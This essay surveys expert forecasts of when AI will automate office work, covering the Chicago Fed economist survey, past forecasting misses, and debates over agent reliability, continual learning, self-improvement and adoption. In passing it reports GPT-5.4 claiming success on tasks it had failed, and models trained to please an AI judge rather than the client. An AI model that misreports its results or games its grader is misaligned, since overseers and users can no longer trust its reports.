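People who study AI timelines closely tend to give earlier dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the changing forecasts of fourteen people and organisations and of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The fourteen include the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The chart's time axis ends in 2046, a year before the superforecasters' median. Between 2023 and 2025, the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues.

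Most of these forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including those of Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus, and only one moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier still. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that a group's forecast can change merely because different people are taking part, a problem that following individuals avoids. The drawback is that FutureSearch chose people whose judgement it trusts and who publish repeated forecasts, which people who think the whole subject premature rarely do.

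The definitions differ as much as the dates.

| Forecast | Work covered | Quality | Cost | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, tasks (2023) | Every task, including physical ones | Better than human workers | Lower than a person's | 2047 |
| AI researchers, occupations (2023) | Every occupation, including physical ones | Better than human workers | Lower than a person's | 2116 |
| Panel experts (2026) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times a person's | 2050, if before 2100 |
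| Superforecasters (2026) | Same as panel experts | Same as panel experts | Same as panel experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FutureSearch's tracker (2026) | Most purely cognitive labour | Better and faster than people | Lower than a person's | Various; the chart ends in 2046 |

FutureSearch admits that it is a stretch to say some of its forecasters use this definition. "Most" cognitive labour is also a much easier threshold to reach than 90% of the tasks in every occupation, because a few professions that are hard to automate could delay the 90% threshold by decades without affecting the other. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used another test, which required machines to do more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET better than the median person paid to do them.

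Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to beat people at every task, including plumbing and surgery, slightly earlier than the 2026 panel expected machines to beat professionals at office work. The panel's test demands higher quality but leaves out physical work. Most of the difference must come from who answered and how.

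None of these definitions requires any organisation to hand work over to machines. The panel's definition doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than a person, so the forecast could come true without giving an employer any reason to use the system.

### The Chicago Fed study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separates what AI will be able to do from how that will affect the economy. The final sample, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, which probably improved the answers but discouraged participation. Only about one in forty of the economists and AI specialists contacted ended up in the sample.

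Each person gave a forecast that took everything into account, and then further forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress:

- AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers;
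- autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days;
- a model can write a book of Pulitzer quality and negotiate the contract for it;
- robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if the system is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios do not specify how many employers use the system. On average, economists put the chance of slow progress at 38.6%, moderate at 47.4% and rapid at 14.0%. The table gives their median forecasts for the United States.

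| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | – | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| White-collar share of the labour force | 20.4% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40% | 62% |

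By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in the overall forecast. The AI specialists were more optimistic, but even they expected growth of only 5.3% a year by 2050 under rapid progress, far short of the tenfold increase in growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

The fall in participation is due to ageing as well as AI, so Karger and colleagues estimate AI's part by comparing scenarios. Participation falls from 62% in early 2026 to 55.0% by 2050 under rapid AI progress and to 59.2% under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to about 270 million adults, is 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. These people have stopped looking for work, so they don't appear in the unemployment rate.

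The economists' strangest forecast is that white-collar workers will make up as large a share of the labour force as they do now, even under the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI surpasses every paralegal and clerical worker by 2030 at no greater cost. Superforecasters expect the share to fall to 16%, but not until 2050. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario puts unemployment at 11.9% in 2030, about twice the economists' figure under rapid progress. The two figures are compatible because the extreme scenario assumes that people use AI for 60% of the tasks it affects, while the economists expect adoption to lag far behind what AI can do.

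The forecasts also range widely around the medians. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full probability distributions and found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 under rapid progress. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labour force.

### What the economists disagree about

People often assume that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ because forecasters disagree about the technology. Cunningham made this argument in 2025. Karger and colleagues tested it by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts are spread. If *Y* is GDP growth and *S* is the scenario,

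Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread that arises because average growth differs between scenarios. Each term has two sources, since a single economist is unsure of the answer and different economists give different answers. For growth in 2030, the shares of the total are:

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Differences between economists |
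|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Only the right-hand column measures disagreement, nearly all of which is about growth within a scenario. For participation in 2050, the corresponding shares are 39.7% and 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly about the economic effects of capable AI, not about how fast AI will progress. But the largest share in the table, 78.7%, comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, which is typically much greater than their disagreement with one another.

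Economists' differing beliefs about the chance of rapid progress have little effect on their overall growth forecasts. The middle half of the economists put that chance between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. By comparison, the middle half of growth forecasts within the moderate scenario alone ran from 2.2% to 3.0%, a spread of 0.8 points.

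A good part of the 16.1% would probably exist without highly capable AI, because differences within a scenario include disagreements that have nothing to do with AI, such as those about trade or immigration. Even under slow progress, the middle half of forecasts spanned 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 under moderate progress. The span was 1.6 points under rapid progress, so highly capable AI does add some disagreement.

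The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, because Karger and colleagues collected full probability ranges only for the rapid and overall forecasts. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Median growth was 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, so differences within that range could move a growth forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. The table counts this as disagreement about growth within a scenario, although it is disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

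Finally, the "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that only just meets the description while another pictures something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because participants' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

A later comparison supports their conclusion. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered similar questions in February 2026. They thought rapid progress was more likely than the study's participants had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

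### Predictions that came too early

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen the sentences to suit it. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation in important fields might be a reality in three to five years.

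Twelve years later, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called ALPAC reviewed the results. It found that correcting a machine's draft took slightly longer than translating from scratch and cost more, and it saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. Most American government funding then ended. From 1977 a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins, which use very few words and constructions, but Google did not launch its free general translator until 2006. Dostert wrongly assumed that a system able to handle sixty selected sentences was most of the way to handling any sentence.

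Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a much broader prediction in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1985 they could not reliably read a handwritten letter. Simon was an expert on both computers and organisations, and later won a Nobel Prize in economics, so ignorance of either subject is unlikely to explain his mistake.

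Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that the technology would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast about ability was reasonable, since programs do match radiologists on some kinds of scan. But his advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that a hospital that could automate the central task would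 no longer need the radiologist.

### Predictions that came too late

Surveys are a fairer test of past forecasting than famous quotations, because people tend to repeat old predictions that were badly wrong. Respondents to a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to translate about as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do both by about 2023, so the first forecast was roughly right and the second was about three years too late.

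Mathematics surprised the researchers far more. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. By 2026, AI systems had solved some famous open problems. The researchers had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could do such mathematics, and to wire a new house ten years before. Murphy and colleagues' panel expected faster progress, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%.

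| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950): a machine that often passes for human in a five-minute chat | About 2000 | 2025 |
| Dostert (1954): useful translation in important fields | 1957–59 | Decades late, except in very narrow fields |
| Simon (1965): any human work | 1985 | Not yet |
| Hinton (2016): better than radiologists | 2021–26 | True of some scans, not of the job |
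| Researchers (2016): translation at a fluent amateur's level | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Researchers (2016): a good high-school essay | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Researchers (2023): a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | 2026 |

Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test soon after the survey closed, although later editions may be harder. In spring 2026, experts predicted that the best model's time horizon at 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

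A single miss doesn't prove that a probability forecast was bad, because a researcher who sees an even chance of something by 2050 also sees some chance of it by 2026. But several misses in the same direction are reason to suspect a bias, and since 2016 most misses on clearly defined tasks have been predicted dates that were too late. Researchers may have made this bias worse in the newer surveys by giving later dates than in 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks, shortly before language models mastered several of them.

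### What the record can teach

The dates forecast for machines to do whole jobs, or all human work, have been far too early, while those recently forecast for tasks with a definite right answer have mostly been too late. Dostert's forecast was too early even though translation is a task, but he was predicting useful translation, which has to be good enough that nobody needs to redo it.

This pattern gives some reason to adjust today's forecasts. If experts expect AI to reach a certain benchmark score in 2030, it would be sensible to plan for that score sooner. If someone sees a demonstration and predicts the end of an occupation in five years, the demonstration probably left out much of the job. It is less clear how to adjust the panel's forecast of 2050, which is about AI's ability but covers every office occupation. The panel's experts may be underestimating AI's progress, as they did on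 programming, or forgetting parts of the work, as Simon did.

Accuracy in the short run doesn't show who is right about the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's results about equally well, and the slight lead of those who expected it later was too small to rule out chance. Two people can predict the same test scores for next year and still differ by decades on when machines will do most work, because they disagree about how much the scores indicate about machines' ability to do that work.

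Forecasts of AI use will be easier to judge, because surveys of workers should show within a few years which were closer. Murphy and colleagues' experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and Karger and colleagues' economists, who answered within months of them, expected about 10%. If AI already assists with well over 18% of hours in 2028, the economists' assumption of slow adoption would look doubtful, and so would their forecasts for 2050.

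## Why experts expect fast or slow automation

Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about what keeps models that score well on tests from completing a day's work. Some think better models will remove the remaining obstacles within a few years. Others think the obstacles lie in how models learn, or in the organisations that would have to use them.

### What the best-known forecasters said, and later revised

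Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most quoted fast forecast. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he repeated the share and the timeframe but wrote that AI would "disrupt" these jobs. That is a weaker claim, since a job can change completely while the same person holds it. He added that AI "more capable than everyone" might arrive in one or two years.

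By May 2026 Dario Amodei was explaining how jobs might survive. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that he immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". In a June policy essay, summarised in the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (凤凰网, 2026), he argued that large and lasting job losses were still quite likely, and might be inherent in a technology that reproduces so much of human thinking. He has therefore softened his wording but not withdrawn his five-year forecast, which runs until May 2030.

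Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, retreated further. In February 2026 he predicted that AI would match people at most or all professional tasks in 12 to 18 months, according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. In June he pointed out that he had said "tasks". *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that he now expected AI to help people complete their tasks, not to replace their roles. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) says the new forecast is about mundane tasks. The distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, but in February he had also said that the tasks would be "fully automated", which is a much stronger claim than that AI will help with mundane ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more direct, saying in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs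 by then and that his "intuitions were just off".

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, depicts AI overtaking the best human programmers in early 2027 and surpassing people at everything by the end of that year. During 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their own forecast dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier.

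Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the start-up Mechanize, said in a 2025 interview that they expected AI to need until about 2045 or later to do all remote work, but that they expected explosive economic growth once it could. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence without fundamentally new ideas. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for slow change less on what models can't do. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), quoted in Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

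All of them have a stake in the question. Amodei's warnings make the technology he sells sound powerful. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have softened his tone because of new evidence or because his earlier warnings had become a political liability, and 凤凰网 links the industry's change of tone to plans to sell shares to the public. Microsoft charges per user for much of its office software, so it would lose revenue if its customers employed fewer people. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models, and Mechanize sells training material to AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan, whose team evaluates AI agents, has also told a machine learning conference that perhaps half its papers should be about evaluation.

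None of this makes anyone's argument wrong. Interests matter most when a speaker relies on evidence that outsiders can't see, such as experience with unreleased models. Readers' motives don't make an argument wrong either. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people's wish that it were true, but the essay could still be right.

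### Do small errors add up?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that their errors compound. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
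| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic can support a forecast of fast automation. Each time developers cut the agent's error rate per step to a tenth, it can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step can let the agent do much more work.

In lectures in 2023, LeCun applied the formula to tokens, but this version of the argument has not held up. He argued that a model that sometimes picks a bad token will eventually leave the path to a correct answer, and that only a major redesign could fix this. Models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A model that couldn't recover from a bad token would need to pick no more than about one in every 95,000 to have a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tokens. Models make visible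 mistakes far more often than that, then go back and correct them.

An agent that can correct its own errors is much more likely to finish a long task. If it gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs none of them, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps contain a lasting error, and the chance rises to 90%.

OpenAI's estimates for its own research agents also conflict with the simple formula. If errors occurred at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, which would imply about 21% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 35%. The difference may arise because agents correct some of their errors. It may also arise because some tasks are easy at any length and others are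 hopeless, which would make the average success rate fall slowly with length even if agents never corrected anything.

Errors that the agent doesn't notice are a more serious problem. In Zapier's analysis, for example, GPT-5.4 reported success on 84% of the tasks it had failed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes his team's attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They grouped ten to twelve measures under four headings:

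- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result each time;
- robustness, or whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings;
- calibration, or whether it can look back at its work and tell if it succeeded;
- operational safety, or whether people can recover from its failures.

Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate is much more useful to an employer if it always fails the same tasks, as GPT-5 partly did in METR's tests, than if it has a 30% chance of failing any task. But consistency is an awkward measure of progress, because an agent that fails the same task every time is perfectly consistent.

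Tawil adds that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people often still have to check all of its work. One wrong figure early in a financial model can mean redoing the rest. Forecasters who expect fast automation point out that people make mistakes too. But colleagues know what sort of mistakes to expect from people, and a model's errors may be harder to spot.

Narayanan predicts that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being used where the stakes are high. Forecasters who expect fast automation think agents will soon combine all three. Narayanan would be wrong if an insurer let a general-purpose agent settle large claims without a person's approval and was still happy to do so a year later.

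### Learning on the job

A new employee whose letter is corrected will probably write a better one next week. A language model's parameters don't change when a user corrects it, so the correction is lost after the conversation unless the software around the model saves it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this the main obstacle to automating office work. In a 2025 essay he compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

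Much of what employees learn at work is not written down. In *The Wrong Apocalypse* (2026), a reply to Amodei's January essay, the financial information company ION Analytics gives examples such as knowing which departures from a template are acceptable and when to report a risk. People learn these practices by taking part, and their colleagues enforce them. ION Analytics argues that disruption will be fast if AI systems can work within existing practices but slow if they need new ones, because organisations resist such changes out of habit, fear and a concern for power.

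Forecasters who expect fast automation reply that notes help a model much more than they help a saxophonist. An agent can read a thousand of a firm's old letters before drafting one, and its scaffold can give it every correction anyone has made. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports another of Amodei's arguments, that developers have already fixed weaknesses many people assumed were inherent.

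Copies of a model might also pool what they learn. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes an exchange in which an interviewer raised this with Nadella. A thousand copies each working 40 hours a week would together gain 40,000 hours of experience every week, or about 20 years of one person's full-time work. Nadella agreed that a single model that saw all the data and learnt continuously would beat every rival. But he said that no model is in that position, because several compete even in programming. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a law firm will not want an agent to use what it learns from the firm's files to help the other side.

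Narayanan doubts that research on continual learning is close to a solution. He thinks most of it aims to stop models from forgetting old facts and skills as they learn new ones. People can find a better way to think about a problem while they work on it, sometimes by sleeping on it, which is more useful than just not forgetting.

Experts who agree about this obstacle may still disagree about how long it will last. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy much later than that.

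If Patel is right about the obstacle, an agent should be hardly more useful to a firm after six months than after one week, unless its developer releases a better model. If saved notes are enough, it should instead improve steadily. Epoch AI's 2026 trial offers some support for Patel, because models with about as much background as a new employee were poor at picking up a style from examples. But each model had only one attempt and no feedback, so the trial was more like an employee's first day. A better test would follow an agent through months of corrections in the same office.

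### Does practice on gradable tasks teach judgement?

Developers can run reinforcement learning cheaply on tasks whose answers a program can check. It is less clear whether training on millions of these tasks also makes a model better at work that no program can check, such as deciding whether a report is worth writing.

Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that training AI models on a wider variety of tasks would make them better at new ones. Early language models needed separate training for each task, but GPT-3 had learnt from so much varied text that it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. They expected reinforcement learning to have a similar effect on a large enough scale. By their estimate, the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1 would take a person about six years of continuous work, while a comparable leap in generality might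 require tasks that would take about 10,000 years. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast.

Developers can also grade work that requires judgement by having an AI judge score each memo or design against a rubric. A model trained on these scores learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, which may not be what a client wants. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did.

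On the other side, Tawil quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of the main researchers behind ChatGPT, who said models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem "very fundamental". Sutskever had earlier expected rapid progress, so this is a notable change of mind, although he now runs a company looking for new methods.

Narayanan thinks AI will remain much better at verifiable tasks than at others. He calls creativity the clearest example of an unverifiable task, since researchers don't even know how to test for it. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to producing great scientific insights, except possibly in a few narrow areas such as Paul Erdős's mathematical problems. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so his claim now looks wrong for that subject. These results don't contradict his broader point, because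 proofs are about the easiest kind of work to verify.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare knowledge work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI shortens the middle layer. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was already only about a third of a software engineer's work. If so, even instant coding would raise an engineer's output by at most half, assuming the other work took as long as before.

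Narayanan and Kapoor also say that better models alone will not overcome the other two layers' resistance to automation. This is harder to accept, because people find out what customers need, and test what they have built, largely by reading, asking questions and thinking. A better model could probably do more of each. But a customer may still want a person to be accountable for the result, however good the model is.

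If Narayanan is right, the gap between checkable work and work of judgement will persist as models improve. If practice on checkable work carries over to judgement, judgement should improve too, perhaps after a delay. METR's November 2026 results support Narayanan's view, because its staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, even though some of the models' other research abilities were growing exponentially. Epoch AI's trials support the opposite view. On work that partly depends on judgement, the best average score rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November, which is a large gain for one month if the two rounds were equally hard.

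### Can AI speed up its own development?

The *AI 2027* scenario relies on a feedback loop. A developer first automates programming, then the rest of AI research. Research speeds up many times over, and the systems it produces soon master everything else, including office work. The other disputes would then hardly matter, because automated researchers would quickly solve the remaining problems.

The loop runs away only if each generation of models speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the next improvement increases. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop, each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each improvement requires 1.3 times as much research as the last. The next two generations take 10.4 and 9.0 months, and in theory infinitely many generations fit into seven and a half years. If the two factors are swapped, the next two take 13.8 and 16 months,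 and progress slows even though AI is helping.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a shortage of research labour limits AI progress. They think AI has advanced largely because developers had more computing power for training and experiments. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from its use throughout the economy, not from automated research.

Narayanan objects that "self-improvement" can mean very different things. At one extreme, a model suggests small changes to its own design and a program keeps those that work, which researchers have been doing in some form for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve it. He also separates self-improvement from three other milestones: humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He compares people who treat these as one goal to explorers who use a single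 name for all the islands of Hawaii, which works from far away but becomes confusing as the ship gets close.

He argues that progress in a laboratory is not enough, pointing out that clinical trials can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. The example is convincing for medicine, but many office tasks give much quicker feedback. An accountant can find out within a day whether the monthly accounts balance.

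Other researchers take positions in between. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) expects AI to surpass people eventually, but describes AI that rewrites its own code as "still in its infancy". It proposes that people and AI do the research together. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects a year or more of rapid progress in the most advanced models, but is less sure which tasks models will master next, apart from coding and other work done by typed commands.

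In 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI's contribution to its own development probably explained most of the speedup. But in Epoch AI's test of open-ended research the same year, AI agents achieved at most 15% of the gains of a method people had invented. Both results could hold if AI speeds up the engineering side of research much more than the invention of new methods.

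The two sides also expect different effects on office work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, faster research leads within months to better performance at everything. Narayanan expects AI self-improvement in the near future to help mainly with what developers can measure, such as a model's speed and efficiency. His account will look more plausible if AI research continues at double its old pace for another year or two but AI's performance on work that requires judgement improves no faster than before.

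### How quickly will organisations hand work over?

Narayanan says that current AI could already transform the economy, and that the remaining barriers lie outside the laboratory. He expects them to disappear over a couple of decades even if models stop improving. Tawil lists many such barriers. For example, companies keep their data in dozens of incompatible systems, nobody is sure who is liable for an AI's mistakes, and licensing rules restrict who may do certain legal, medical and financial work. For comparison, factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity.

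Tasks may also be hard to separate. *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, describes most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together", as quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Tawil's example is a financial manager who makes investment decisions and builds the models behind them. She could leave the models to AI, but she may want to build them herself to understand their assumptions, or to have an analyst who can answer questions about them.

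Those who expect fast automation reply that software spreads more easily than machinery. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, while an office with computers can start using an agent once someone has set up an account and given it access to the files. Chicago Booth Review cites research showing that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. According to Ojha, Amodei accepts that slow adoption gives people more time, but he expects start-ups to connect AI to old systems or, if that fails, to replace the companies that hesitate. Whole organisations might then disappear before individual jobs do.

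Tawil mentions an experiment that gives this some support, in which early-stage start-ups chosen at random for training in how to use AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. But such firms often have very little revenue, so the result is weak evidence that they could displace a bank.

Another argument for slow automation is that customers and courts want a person to be responsible. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. This is a better reason to expect a role to survive than to expect as many people to fill it, because the law may require only one signature. If an accountant who used to sign off the work of five juniors can sign off the work of AI agents instead, she keeps her job but no longer needs the juniors.

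Employment then depends on how much more people buy when the work gets cheaper. Amodei's example of a job that is 90% automated makes each worker ten times as productive. Suppose the price falls by 90% as a result, and let ε be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to prices. If it is constant, sales grow by a factor of 10^ε and employment changes by a factor of

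10^(ε − 1).

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, about 32% of the jobs remain. If it is 1, employment stays the same, and if it is 1.5, employment more than triples. Tawil thinks demand for many professional services is probably elastic, but doubts that companies would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much.

Experts on both sides cite historical examples. Narayanan estimates that employment in software engineering has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since the days of machine code, although each new generation of tools made programmers far more productive. He also cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Lichtenberg cites the same machines as a warning, because the number of tellers later fell sharply. Each is right about part of the period, since teller numbers in the United States grew for years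 while cash machines spread, then fell after customers began to bank online.

Earlier technologies also left people with other work to do. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who worries that AI may learn new skills faster than displaced workers can retrain, and so end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". The economist Anton Korinek adds that machines could learn any newly created jobs too. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expects unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point while workers adjust. Korinek's argument depends on AI improving until it can do nearly all valuable work, so anyone who rejects the fast side's view of the earlier disputes has little reason to accept his argument.

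Evidence from 2026 shows rapid growth in use but slow change in organisations. The number of people using OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in six months, yet only a quarter of American businesses used AI. In March 2025 New York began asking employers to disclose on official layoff notices whether AI was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Willison (2026), use the first full year of filings, from more than 160 companies, to support their view that AI is not causing mass unemployment. However, these notices, like unemployment rates by occupation, do not count the junior workers whom companies never hire.

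Amodei's account implies that new firms with very few employees will soon start taking customers from established ones, first in fields such as bookkeeping where clients can easily switch. Narayanan's account implies that established firms will mostly keep their customers and redesign jobs over many years. Firms' revenue and headcount could distinguish between these outcomes well before national unemployment figures do.
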